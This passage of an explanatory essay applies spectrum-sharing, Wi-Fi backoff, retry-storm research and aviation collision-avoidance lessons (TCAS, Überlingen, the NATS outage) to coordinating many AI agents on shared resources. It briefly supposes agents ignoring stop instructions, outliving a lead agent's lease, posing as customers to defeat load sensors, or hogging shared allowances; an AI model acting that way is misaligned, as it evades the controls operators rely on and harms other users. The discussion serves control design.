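These are the lowest possible renewal rates because they assume each agent renews at the last moment, when one lost message would force it to stop. Google's four-minute permissions with a heartbeat every minute leave room for a few failures. One-minute leases renewed every 20 seconds would do the same for agents but raise the load to 5,000 renewals a second. *A Study of Timing Constraints and SAS Overload of SAS-CBSD Protocol* examined how renewals fail when too many radios depend on one database, using databases that could handle 40 and 60 requests a second. At 40 requests a second, a server can renew at most 2,400 leases once a minute.

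The coordinator can reduce the number of renewals by giving short leases only to agents whose work could quickly cause harm, as spectrum databases do near the coast. If 5,000 of the 100,000 agents can change live systems and renew every minute, while the rest renew every hour, the total falls to about 110 renewals a second.

A short lease doesn't help much when a single action can do the damage. A base station's power limit restricts how much interference it can cause in five minutes, but an agent can send a $50,000 payment in a second. The agent's lease should limit amounts as well as time, for instance to $500 per payment and ten payments per minute. Larger payments still need individual approval.

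The agents and background programs that a lead agent starts need the same treatment as phones. If the lead agent loses its lease, they should lose theirs too, or they could carry on without it. The simplest way to ensure this is never to give them a lease that ends later than the lead agent's.

Leases would also let agents use capacity its owner has left idle. If one company isn't using its two hourly slots on the test server, other companies' agents could run tests there until the owner returns. A set of tests takes 20 minutes, though, and interrupting it wastes the work unless the server can save its progress. Tasks that can stop and resume within seconds suit this bottom tier better.

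### Where the lease has to be checked

In radio, the transmitter enforces its own lease. Neither the database nor the ship can block the signal, so the scheme depends on certified equipment that switches off when the lease ends. Such a check would be unreliable in an AI agent, because its operator can alter the software and the agent may misread or ignore an instruction to stop.

The resource should check the lease instead. Each lease could be a digitally signed record of who may do what and until when. Before carrying out a request, the code repository or the bank's interface would verify the signature and compare the expiry time with its own clock, without having to contact the coordinator each time. An expired lease would then be useless even to a hostile agent. But the lease doesn't restrain an agent that also has an ordinary password the bank still accepts.

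A lease has to be checked when the action it permits takes effect. Suppose an agent confirms that its lease on a function is valid, then spends 90 seconds writing code. If the lease expires during that time and another agent obtains a new one, saving the first agent's change could overwrite the second agent's work. The repository can prevent this by numbering successive leases and rejecting any change submitted with a lower number than the latest.

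Expiry can't undo what an agent has already done. An agent that copied customer records during a valid lease still has the copy afterwards. Leases therefore work better for continuing uses, such as running tests or sending requests, than for access to secrets.

A coordinator could manage some of these resources the way combined interference is calculated, by adding up all the leases. This could keep the three companies' total requests within the bank's limit. Code changes can't be added up, so the coordinator would still have to test them together.

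### What could play the part of the radar sensor

Radar sensors protect a user who never asks for a slot. For AI agents, the closest equivalents to that user are people and existing services that should not have to book time with a coordinator, such as customers paying through a live website or a maintainer repairing the code by hand.

For the website, the sensor could be a program that measures how long customers wait. If payments normally take half a second and start taking two seconds, the coordinator would stop renewing the leases of agents that share the server. With one-minute leases, those agents would be off the server within a minute. For the repository, the signal could be a maintainer opening a file to edit it. Agents' leases on that file would then lapse.

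Such a sensor has to distinguish the protected user from other traffic. Radar pulses look different from mobile signals, but an agent's request to a website can look just like a customer's. A surge in agent requests could therefore be mistaken for a surge in customer requests, or could hide a real one. The server could require agents to use a separate entrance, so that the sensor counted only customers' requests. This would work like the protected zones around the coastal sensors, but agents could defeat it by pretending to be customers.

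Some protected uses give off no signal that a sensor could detect in time. A maintainer considering a change hasn't opened a file yet, and a company may want no changes during a product launch. A shared calendar like the Defense Department's would suit planned events. For the rest, the sensor can only react to early signs of harm, such as failed payments, and its designers have to decide how many false alarms to accept. If it suspends 30 agents for ten minutes by mistake, the companies lose a total of five hours of the agents' work.

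## Sharing a radio band without individual permission

A home Wi-Fi router relies on *licence-exempt use*, which lets anyone transmit with a device that obeys technical rules, such as a limit on power. Regulators enforce these rules by certifying equipment, as Bustamante, Gomez and colleagues explain in *Unassigned Spectrum* (2023). In most bands, the router doesn't consult a database before it transmits. All users have an equal right to transmit, so a householder has no claim against a neighbour whose lawful baby monitor slows the Wi-Fi.

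The power limit keeps most interference local. A router's signal fades within tens of metres, so households at opposite ends of a street can use the same channel at once. Devices within range of each other have to share the channel without a coordinator to set the order in which they transmit.

### Transmitting at random

The simplest method is to let each device transmit without waiting for a turn. In the late 1960s, the University of Hawaii began work on linking computer terminals to its central computer by radio. Terminals are silent most of the time, so a separate slice of the channel for each would have sat mostly idle. *The ALOHA System* (Abramson, 1970) describes a design in which each terminal sends a *packet*, a short burst of data, whenever it has one. The central station acknowledges every packet that arrives intact. Abramson assumed that two overlapping packets would destroy each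 other and that both terminals would then resend theirs. The terminals had to wait different lengths of time before resending, or the packets would collide again.

Let G, the *offered load*, be the average number of packets that all the terminals together start in the time it takes to send one. It includes repeats as well as new packets. A packet gets through only if no other packet starts while it is on the air or in the packet-time before that. This window is two packet-times long, and an average of 2G packets start in a window of that length. If they start at random and independently, the chance that there are none is e^(−2G). The throughput, or share of the channel's capacity that carries successful packets, is therefore

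G·e^(−2G).

It peaks at G = 0.5, where it equals 1/(2e), or about 18%.

A later version divided time into slots one packet long and let terminals start sending only at the beginning of a slot. A packet then collides only with others in its own slot, which halves the window in which a collision can occur. The throughput is therefore G·e^(−G), which peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when G = 1.

| Offered load G | Throughput without slots | Throughput with slots |
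|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 30% |
| 1 | 14% | 37% |
| 2 | 4% | 27% |
| 3 | 1% | 15% |

Past the peak, sending more packets reduces the number that get through. Suppose new packets arrive at 15% of the channel's capacity. Without slots, the channel can carry them at an offered load of about 0.25. But if a burst pushes the load to 1, only 13.5% gets through, which is less than arrives. The failed packets are sent again, so the load rises further and even less gets through. Abramson reports that simulations closely matched the formula at throughputs below 15% and tended to become unstable above that.

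The method wastes more than four-fifths of the channel but needs very little equipment. Abramson calculated that it could support 162 active users who each sent a packet every 30 seconds. Mobile phones still use the method to make first contact with a network, according to *History of Communications*, a later account of the project.

### Listening and waiting

Wi-Fi devices avoid most collisions by listening before they transmit. In common versions, a device waits until the channel has been quiet for a few dozen microseconds (millionths of a second). It then draws a random number from 0 to 15 and counts down from it in steps of 9 microseconds, pausing whenever another device transmits. At zero, it sends its packet.

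On Abramson's channel, another terminal could ruin a one-millisecond packet by starting to transmit at any point in a two-millisecond window. Two Wi-Fi devices that can hear each other collide only if their countdowns reach zero in the same 9-microsecond step, a window more than 200 times shorter.

A radio can't detect other transmissions while it is sending, so a Wi-Fi device treats a missing acknowledgement as a sign of a collision. It then draws its next random wait from 0 to 31 instead of 0 to 15. The range doubles after each further failure, up to a limit of 0 to 1,023, and returns to 0 to 15 after a success. Waits therefore tend to lengthen when more devices are competing, even though no device has a count of the others. If ten devices draw from 16 numbers, there is a 28% chance that two or more tie for the shortest wait. With 32 numbers, the chance is 15%.

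Listening fails when two devices can't hear each other. Laptops at opposite ends of a house may both hear the router in the middle, find the channel quiet and transmit at the same time. They can avoid this by first sending the router a short request. The router's reply signals other devices within its range to wait.

### Benkler's case for open bands

In *Overcoming Agoraphobia*, Benkler (1998) argues that there is no such thing as spectrum to own, and that "spectrum management" means regulating how people use equipment to communicate. He thought governments could treat radios like cars, which anyone can buy and drive under the rules of the road. Exclusive rights suited older technology, which needed one powerful transmitter on a narrow channel, but digital devices could share a wide range of frequencies. If devices shared frequencies, companies would compete to sell better equipment instead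 of bidding for licences.

Benkler's example was an FCC order of January 1997 that opened 300 megahertz around 5 gigahertz, now a main Wi-Fi band, to licence-exempt devices. He conceded that economic theory doesn't settle whether open or exclusive bands are more efficient. But he wanted regulators to leave room for open bands before companies had invested in exclusive ones, because the choice would be hard to reverse. He also valued a network on which people could communicate without an owner's consent.

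Two people who want to transmit at once still conflict, even if we call spectrum a matter of equipment. The FCC worried that the new band would suffer a "tragedy of the commons", in which each user gains by taking more, and together they ruin the resource for everyone.

Citizens Band radio somewhat supports that worry. The FCC intended the service for short voice messages and limited conversations to five minutes. Anyone could get a licence by filling in a form. In the 1970s, truckers started using it to evade the national speed limit of 55 miles an hour. Its popularity then boomed, and the channels became badly congested. Bustamante and colleagues describe the users' culture as more anti-authoritarian than protective of the shared resource. Some users did cooperate, and as many as 800 local volunteer teams monitored an emergency channel. Amateur radio operators, who must pass an exam and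 often belong to clubs, have governed their bands much more successfully.

Murtazashvili, Palida and Weiss find in *Institutional Diversity in Spectrum Sharing* that informal agreements have worked best in small, homogeneous communities. Wi-Fi has thrived even though its users are numerous and varied, probably because its signals carry only tens of metres, compared with about 15 miles for Citizens Band, and its devices take turns automatically, however their owners behave. Congestion still occurs where many routers operate close together, and some condominium associations coordinate their residents' channels.

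### When mobile networks entered the Wi-Fi bands

Automatic etiquette works less well when a new type of device follows different rules. In the mid-2010s, mobile companies proposed to carry some of their traffic in the Wi-Fi bands with a technology called LTE-U. It switched on and off on a timer and stayed on for more or less of the time depending on how much Wi-Fi it detected, but it didn't listen before each transmission. US rules allowed this, while European and Japanese rules required devices to listen first. Wi-Fi's supporters had no legal claim against equipment that met the US rules, so, as Bustamante and colleagues note, they objected at the policy level.

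A mobile transmitter can leave the channel free for Wi-Fi half of the time and still share it unfairly. Suppose Wi-Fi devices send packets lasting 2 milliseconds, one after another. If the mobile transmitter is on for 40 milliseconds and off for 40, about 20 packets start in each quiet period, and the last is lost because it is still being sent when the transmitter comes back on. If the transmitter is on for 4 milliseconds and off for 4, only about two packets start in each quiet period, so about half are lost. The Wi-Fi devices treat these losses as collisions and wait longer before sending again, while the mobile transmitter keeps to its timer.

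Companies that tested LTE-U alongside Wi-Fi got conflicting results. Google reported in 2015 that LTE-U could slow Wi-Fi severely, while Qualcomm, a developer of LTE-U, reported that it affected Wi-Fi no more than another Wi-Fi network would. The results depended on the timer settings and on whether the two systems could detect each other's signals. The industry agreed on a test plan in 2016, and the FCC approved the first equipment in February 2017. Mobile companies later favoured a version that checked for other transmissions before sending.

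A company could cause the same trouble on a shared server. If its agents send a large batch of requests every minute regardless of the load, other agents that slow down after a failure will give way to them every time.

### Devices that wait less

A device can also cheat by drawing from a smaller range of numbers. The table shows the possible outcomes when two devices each draw once.

| Ranges | Device A goes first | Device B goes first | They collide |
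|---|---|---|---|
| Both draw from 0–15 | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| A draws from 0–3, B from 0–15 | 84% | 9% | 6% |
| Both draw from 0–3 | 38% | 38% | 25% |

Device A gains by cheating no matter what device B does, but if both cheat, both do worse than if neither had. The damage is greater with more devices. If ten devices each draw a random whole number from 0 to 3, the first attempt ends in a collision 81% of the time.

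The Wi-Fi standard lets voice calls draw their random wait from 0 to 3 slots, because speech that arrives late is useless. A device could therefore cheat by labelling a file download as a call. Researchers have proposed that the router choose each sender's wait, so that it can detect packets sent too early. A router can also compare devices' average waits over many packets, though a device whose waits seem too short may simply be unable to detect the others' transmissions.

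### Retry delays for AI agents

An AI agent whose request fails is much like a terminal on Abramson's channel, because it must decide when to try again without knowing who else is sending. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 conversations at once and made the main AI provider fail. Clients that retried at fixed intervals exceeded the backup provider's rate limit and locked themselves out. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of such faults, explains that clients that fail together also retry together, which uses up the limit again.

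Suppose the three companies' 30 agents each have ten requests fail because of a brief fault at the bank's trial interface. The bank accepts 600 requests a minute and, as some services do, counts refused requests towards the limit. If the agents resend every failed request once a second, the bank receives 18,000 a minute and the agents never get back under the limit. If they instead resend each one once, at a random moment in the next minute, the bank receives 300 and can accept them all.

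The agents don't know that 300 requests are waiting, so they can't choose the right window in advance. They can find it by repeatedly doubling the window, as Wi-Fi devices do. With a one-second window, all 300 requests arrive within a second. After five doublings, the window is 32 seconds and an average of about nine requests arrive each second, just within the bank's limit of ten.

Doubling the delay before each retry doesn't spread out agents' requests unless the delay also varies enough at random. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that manages several agents' requests to an AI provider. Its retry delay doubles each time, but the random part never exceeds the base delay. With a base of one second, a delay that has doubled four times lasts between 16 and 17 seconds, so agents that fail at the same moment retry within a second of one another. This is workable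 in HiveMind because the program also limits how many requests are in progress. Agents at separate companies don't share such a limit, so they should choose their delays at random from the whole range between zero and the maximum. Otherwise, many will have the same default delays because they use the same software libraries or underlying model.

### Limiting the number of retries

Random delays spread requests out but don't reduce their number. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. A fault cuts its capacity to 600, and retries double the load to 1,400. When capacity returns to 1,000, the retries keep the service overloaded. The paper counts 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon's cloud service over a decade as failures that outlasted their cause.

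In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) produced such a failure on a server running an AI model. They overloaded it for 107 seconds, then reduced new calls to 60% of its capacity. Clients gave up on each attempt after two minutes and retried up to three times, after a random wait of at most three seconds. Four attempts per call raised the load from 60% to 240% of capacity. None of the calls made in the next 12 minutes got an answer in time, although the server was completing work at 95–98% of its capacity, because it was working on attempts that the clients had already abandoned. Without retries, the server recovered in eight to nine minutes.

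Pandey and Singh consider random delays that double after each attempt enough to prevent retry storms. Zhang and Wang's experiment shows that random delays can fail without doubling, which is compatible with that view. They also tested two server-side remedies. One was a *retry budget*, which refused retries once they exceeded 10% of first attempts. The other attached each retry to the original request if the server was still working on it, so the retry added no work.

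| Treatment of retries | Calls answered from the overload itself | Calls answered from 2 to 12 minutes afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 51–53% | None |
| Retry budget | 51–54% | 82–85% |
| Attached to the original request | All | All |

These figures are for one of the three models tested and count answers that arrived within 14 minutes. Attaching retries saved every call, but nearly half of the calls from the overload were answered late. This method also requires all attempts at a call to carry the same identifier. It failed when the server cancelled a request as soon as the client disconnected, but waiting ten seconds before cancelling fixed that.

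A retry budget is simpler and doesn't depend on the agents' voluntary restraint. If retries are limited to 10% of first attempts, and first attempts use 60% of capacity, the total load can reach only 66%. The total stays within capacity as long as first attempts use less than about 91% of it.

Banning retries altogether would be a mistake. Agyemang and colleagues ran 11 coding agents through one account, and three failed from connection errors after using about 45,000 tokens each. They judge that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three failures. In their simulations, agents couldn't recover from an error, and 82% of them still failed with a limit on simultaneous requests but no retries. Automatic retries helped more than any other single measure.

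### Sensing load and capping spending

Agents can also listen before they send. Many interfaces report the remaining allowance with each reply, and HiveMind pauses its agents when little is left. It also gradually raises the number of simultaneous requests while replies are quick, and halves it when they slow down or fail. The shared service has to report the allowance, because one company's gateway can't detect another's traffic, just as a laptop may not detect another at the far end of the house. Agents also need to wait for random intervals before sending, because if 30 agents see that ten requests remain and each sends one immediately, 20 will fail.

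A cap on requests or spending limits how much trouble one agent can cause, much as a power limit does for a radio. HiveMind gives each agent a budget of tokens, warns it at 85%, and saves its work and stops it at 100%. If a request costs one cent, an agent with $20 a day can send 2,000. The background programs in Anthropic's job-queue test, which requested a slot 30 times a second, would have reached that limit in 67 seconds.

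The cap must count failed attempts, or it won't restrain retries. Some cloud services automatically add servers when demand is heavy, so a retry storm may produce a large bill instead of an outage. *RetryGuard* (2025) calls this a self-inflicted "Denial-of-Wallet". As with quotas, each operator also needs an overall cap, however many agents it runs.

### Where etiquette is enough

The bank's trial interface suits this approach well because each request uses a tiny part of the allowance, agents can retry refused requests, and the interface can report how busy it is. Most agents must comply, but one company's agents could still take the whole allowance by never waiting. If the bank limits each of the three companies to four of the ten requests allowed per second, the other two still have six between them, slightly less than their equal shares.

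Etiquette works worse for the test server, which can run two sets of tests at a time, each taking 20 minutes. If agents picked one of the two places at random at the start of each 20-minute slot, and sets in the same place ruined each other, the server would complete at most 37% of its six sets an hour, or about two, whereas with a queue it could complete all six. Etiquette is also unsuitable for payments to suppliers, because waiting and trying again doesn't undo a duplicate payment.

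Code changes are often reversible, but agents can't always detect a conflict. An agent can check whether anyone else is editing a file, and wait if so. The agent that changed prices from dollars to cents would have found no one else editing its file, because the invoice page that depended on it was in a different file.

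## Collision avoidance and failure of the coordinator

Aircraft can't recover from a collision the way radios can, by resending the lost packet. Airliners therefore carry equipment that detects approaching aircraft and tells the pilots how to avoid them, whether or not a controller has noticed the danger. Controllers also have procedures for when their own computers fail.

### Three layers of protection

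*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of defence against aircraft collisions. The first is planning, such as assigning odd thousands of feet to eastbound flights and even thousands to westbound ones so that opposing traffic flies at different heights. In the second, controllers keep aircraft apart in flight. The last is collision avoidance equipment, which is most active in the final minute before a potential collision.

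Several layers are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose controllers miss one conflict in 1,000 and the onboard equipment fails to resolve one in 50. If the failures are independent, one conflict in 50,000 gets past both. If the equipment relied on the controllers' radar and failed whenever they did, one in 1,000 would get past both. Onboard equipment therefore takes its own measurements.

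The United States required this equipment on large aircraft after collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986. Between 1970 and 2025, jet traffic worldwide grew eightfold, while the risk of a mid-air collision fell by a factor of nearly a hundred, to about one in 650 million flight hours. Katz and colleagues also credit better air traffic control and training, so the equipment's share of the improvement is hard to determine.

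### How two aircraft choose opposite manoeuvres

The equipment on most airliners is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). In simplified form, it works like this:

1. It sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically with their identity and altitude. The time the reply takes gives the distance.
2. It extends both flight paths in straight lines and calculates when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be.
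3. If both figures are below set thresholds, it issues a *traffic advisory*, which tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the threat grows, it issues a *resolution advisory*, which tells them to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.
4. To choose a direction, it projects a climb and a descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the one that leaves more vertical distance.
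5. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough distance.

Suppose two aircraft at the same height are 30 seconds from colliding. If one of them starts to descend after five seconds, at 1,500 feet a minute, it will be about 625 feet lower when their paths cross. If the other climbs at the same rate, they will be 1,250 feet apart. But if both descend, they will still be at the same height.

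The aircraft with the lower transponder address chooses first. Its equipment sends the other aircraft a message such as "do not climb", and the other aircraft's equipment then limits its options to descents. Katz and colleagues note that the two could get better results by sharing all their measurements and calculating a joint plan, but this would take more communication and computing. Earlier simulations found that TCAS reduces the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow the advice.

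### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo plane near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both aircraft had working TCAS. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs what happened.

Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles, and were controlled from a centre in Zurich. One controller was handling all of the centre's traffic because his colleague had gone to rest, as managers had allowed for years on quiet nights. He was working at two desks on two radio frequencies. Technicians were changing the radar system, and their work had disabled the visual conflict alert, which would have warned him roughly two and a half minutes before the collision. He didn't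 know it was off. The main telephone lines were down too, and because of a fault in the backup system, he was busy trying repeatedly to call another airport about a third aircraft. A controller in Karlsruhe noticed the conflict two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through to Zurich.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
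| 21:34:49 | | The controller tells the crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend"; the crew starts to do so | The crew starts to descend; TCAS: "climb" |
| 21:35:03 | Descending | The controller repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "increase descent" | Descending |
| 21:35:19 | The crew reports a TCAS descent; the controller doesn't hear it | Descending |
| 21:35:24 | Descending | TCAS: "increase climb" |
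| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

A co-pilot without official duties on the Tupolev pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. Meanwhile, the controller thought he had solved the problem and turned to the third aircraft.

The aircraft collided because the controller instructed the Tupolev to descend while TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend, and both crews complied. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. They might also have missed each other if the Boeing had stayed level while the Tupolev descended.

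The BFU blamed the collision on the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against the TCAS advisory. It also blamed staffing in Zurich and unclear international rules. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The investigators assumed that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first.

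### Which instruction takes priority

Before the accident, ICAO (2002) had training guidance under which a pilot with conflicting instructions "should follow" the resolution advisory. In October 2002, the German investigators urged it to make this a requirement. Eurocontrol (2007) quotes the stricter ICAO rule that pilots "shall" follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. British law has the same rule, in the CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, with an exception if following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. (The CAA is Britain's aviation regulator.)

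The rule applies only once the crew receives a resolution advisory. Until then, they must obey the controller. Drozdowski's *ACAS Bulletin 22* reminds pilots of this after several of them ignored instructions because of a traffic advisory or something on their display.

According to the *ACAS Safety Letter* (2002), a controller stops being responsible for separating an aircraft that is responding to an advisory and must not try to change its path. The controller becomes responsible again when they acknowledge that the crew has resumed its clearance. This works only if the controller knows about the advisory. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report theirs, partly because the radio channel was busy, so the investigators also recommended sending advisories to controllers automatically.

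In a later incident that Eurocontrol describes, two airliners received TCAS advice that conflicted with a controller's instructions. Both crews followed TCAS, and the aircraft passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart. In another, which Learmount reports on Flight International's website, a Boeing 767 crew climbed as the controller asked, while TCAS told it to descend and an Airbus to climb. The two aircraft passed only 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally. A controller may have a better view of the surrounding traffic, but TCAS has newer measurements and has already arranged for the other aircraft to move the opposite way.

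### How ACAS X computes its advice

TCAS depends on many hand-written rules, and changing one can have hard-to-predict effects elsewhere. It also gives many unnecessary warnings in today's denser traffic. Its successor is ACAS X, which the US standards body RTCA accepted in September 2018, according to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018).

ACAS X looks up its advice in a table its designers computed in advance. For each situation, the table gives an expected penalty for every possible advisory, including none, and the equipment picks the one with the lowest. A situation consists of the difference in height between the two aircraft, their vertical speeds, the previous advisory and the time until they are horizontally close.

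The designers assign a very large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A method called *dynamic programming* then starts at the moment when the aircraft meet and works backwards in steps. At each step, it calculates the average penalty for each advisory, weighting the possible outcomes by their probabilities, and records the result. The outcomes are uncertain because pilots react at different speeds and the other aircraft may change course.

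Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and 10 for an advisory, and the equipment chooses the option with the lower expected penalty. If the chance of collision is 0.05% without an advisory and 0.01% with one, the expected penalty is 5 points for waiting and 11 for issuing the advisory, so the equipment issues no advisory. If the chances are 0.5% and 0.02%, the expected penalties are 50 and 12, so it issues one. When the sensors can't distinguish these two situations, the equipment averages the penalties, weighted by the probability of each situation. If the first has an 80% probability, the averages are 14 points for waiting and 11.2 for the advisory, so the equipment issues the advisory even though the situation is probably harmless.

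This method can produce surprising advice. If both aircraft are level and at nearly the same height, it may be better to wait a little until it is clear which will end up higher. When there are several intruders, ACAS X picks the manoeuvre whose worst outcome is least bad.

ACAS Xu is a version for uncrewed aircraft, which often climb too slowly to rely on vertical manoeuvres. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists its five horizontal options: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Turns are harder to coordinate than climbs because two aircraft that meet head-on should turn the same way, for instance both to their own right, but should turn in opposite directions when one is overtaking the other. ACAS Xu therefore uses a second table to choose the message it sends to the other aircraft.

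### What small drones can detect

Small drones that deliver parcels have fewer ways to detect other aircraft. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, interviewed officials and industry about them for *Transforming Aviation* (February 2026).

| Equipment | What it can detect | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | Aircraft that broadcast their GPS position | Misses all other aircraft; hills can block the signal, and GPS can fail |
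| Camera | Aircraft in view, including those that don't broadcast | Confuses aircraft with birds; clouds get in the way |
| Microphones | Engine and propeller noise | Wind and traffic noise |
| Ground radar | Nearby aircraft, day or night | Short range; hard to move |

Most of the more than 1,000 FAA waivers for drone flights beyond the operator's sight rely on ADS-B receivers, which detect aircraft that broadcast their position. But gliders, balloons and some crop dusters and helicopters don't have to broadcast, and some military and police aircraft may switch their signal off. Drones could carry extra sensors to detect these aircraft, but the added weight would make a collision more dangerous.

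Drones also generally can't broadcast their position through ADS-B. The FAA forbids it because so many drones could saturate the frequencies that crewed aircraft use. A drone may therefore detect a helicopter whose pilot doesn't know the drone is there, and it can't send a message like TCAS's "do not climb". Under the FAA's proposed rules, crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would nevertheless have to yield to drones that broadcast theirs by other means. When an advisory committee recommended a similar rule, the FAA objected that some of those crewed aircraft might be unable to yield.

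The FAA wants all aircraft to share their positions electronically in a system it expects to start operating around 2035. Its officials say this will require new technology for two-way communication between drones and other aircraft. But GAO found that the FAA had not set out specific actions or technical milestones for developing this technology, and its roadmap for drone detection had no milestones after 2026. FAA officials blamed limited resources. The Department of Transportation agreed with GAO that the FAA should fill these gaps.

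### One flight plan stops two computers

Onboard equipment helps aircraft avoid collisions that are less than a minute away, but it can't manage all the traffic in an airspace. When a coordinator's systems fail, controllers have to cut traffic to what they can still handle.

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped Britain's automatic flight planning within about 20 seconds. According to the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris and met all the filing rules. It included a waypoint (a named point on the route) with the code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. Eurocontrol's software then added more waypoints, as it normally does, including Deauville in France, which has the same code.

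NATS's software looked for the point where the flight would leave British airspace. It rejected two added waypoints because they weren't in the airline's original plan. It then tried Deauville, whose code is DVL, and accepted it because DVL was in the original plan. But that DVL was a waypoint in North Dakota, so the flight appeared to leave British airspace before entering it. The software disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan and disconnected itself too.

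The two computers were in separate rooms with separate power supplies, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS's specification covered duplicate codes, but the manufacturer left out the logic to handle them. The system had previously processed more than 15 million flight plans, none with this combination of waypoints.

Restarting didn't help, because the faulty plan stayed at the front of the queue and caused another failure each time. NATS's engineers took about four hours to call in the manufacturer, which estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes.

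In the meantime, staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 700 to 800. Controllers still had stored data for the next four hours, but it was becoming less accurate as flights changed speed or route. Staff therefore gave priority to updating flights already in the air. At NATS's request, Eurocontrol held other flights on the ground. It limited traffic in British airspace to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, to 60 from 12:20 and to 30 from 13:00. NATS began to relax the limits at 15:24 and lifted the last at 18:03.

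The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, but there were no reports of safety incidents as a direct result. NATS argued that shutting down was the safest response because the software couldn't determine whether one plan was faulty or many. That is a good reason to stop sending data to controllers, but it doesn't justify giving the same plan to the backup. The manufacturer conceded that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented this.

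### A network fault grounds American flights

On 13 November 2026, the FAA halted departures across the United States for almost five hours. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) gives the agency's account that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds flooded the FAA's network and disrupted radar and radio at 17 of its 22 en route centres. The traffic came from one site in Texas and one in Arkansas, and the network recovered when its operator blocked both. The operator had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said a network update had caused a crash. The FAA was still investigating the root cause when it released its statement.

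About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began, and all of them landed safely. Some radar feeds and radio frequencies still worked, and controllers could use them for these flights because no new ordinary flights were joining them. Urgent medical, police and military flights continued.

In both countries, the procedure relied on aircraft at the gate being safe and needing almost no attention. The coordinator could stop new flights at once and use its remaining capacity for those already in the air.

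### Stop rules that don't need the coordinator

An agent's equivalent of TCAS would be a check that runs just before an action takes effect and works even if the coordinator is down. Suppose agents from two of the companies that share a payments library are about to pay the same hosting bill. Each checks the supplier's payment record and finds the other's attempt. If both continue, the supplier gets paid twice, but if both stop, it doesn't get paid at all. As with aircraft, they need to do opposite things, so the agent with the lower identification number could pay and send the other a "do not pay" message.

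Pilots gain nothing from a low transponder address, but agents might compete for something both want, such as the last test slot of the day. If the lower number won, a company could register low numbers to win every time. The agents could instead compare numbers they calculate from their identities and the slot's start time, so that the winner varies.

The check should also be a separate program, because an agent that has misread a bill may misread the warning too. Like ACAS X, the check could intervene only when the expected harm outweighs the disruption caused by intervening.

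### Orders that conflict

Agents will sometimes receive instructions that make sense separately but are harmful together. Suppose the coordinator tells an agent to release a new version of the payments library. A monitoring program then detects that customers are paying twice and orders the agent to stop. Under a rule like aviation's, the monitor's order would take priority until the monitor reported that the problem was over, and then the coordinator would be in charge again.

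The monitor should also notify the coordinator automatically. Otherwise, the coordinator might assume the first agent had released the new version and tell a second agent to switch customers to it. An agent that sees a warning but no order to stop could pause and ask the coordinator, but it shouldn't invent its own manoeuvre.

This priority should cover only a few kinds of order, such as stopping or reversing a release. The agent also needs a way to verify that the order is genuine, or a competitor could halt its work with false alarms.

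### Backups that fail differently

If an AI model approves the companies' code changes, a second copy of it is a weak backup. The copy would help if a server broke, but a change that crashed or misled the first copy would probably do the same to the second. A different model would be better, though it might share some flaws with the first. A simple program with fixed rules would be more independent. It could approve changes to documentation and refuse everything else until the main system recovers.

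The coordinator should also set aside any request that makes it fail, instead of passing it to the backup. The British flight planning system had no such function, partly because later messages may update earlier ones, so skipping one can corrupt the data. A code repository records which changes build on which, so the coordinator could hold back a suspect change and any that depend on it, and process the rest.

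The coordinator needs to be able to cut off the source of a flood of requests. Eight of the background programs in Anthropic's job-queue test, each sending 30 requests a second, would match the rate that destabilised the FAA's old network. A modern server could handle far more than that, but 1,000 agents could run far more than eight such programs. Each company's agents should connect through a separate gateway, so that the coordinator can block one company's agents without stopping the others.

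People can do an automatic coordinator's work, but much more slowly. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more staff to enter 80% of the usual number of flight plans by hand. In the payments example, the agents submit 30 changes an hour, but one person can approve only six. If the approving system fails while four agents are partway through releasing changes to customers, the person should deal with those changes first, which takes 40 minutes. The other agents should wait until that is done before submitting new changes, at no more than six an hour.

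### Safe default states

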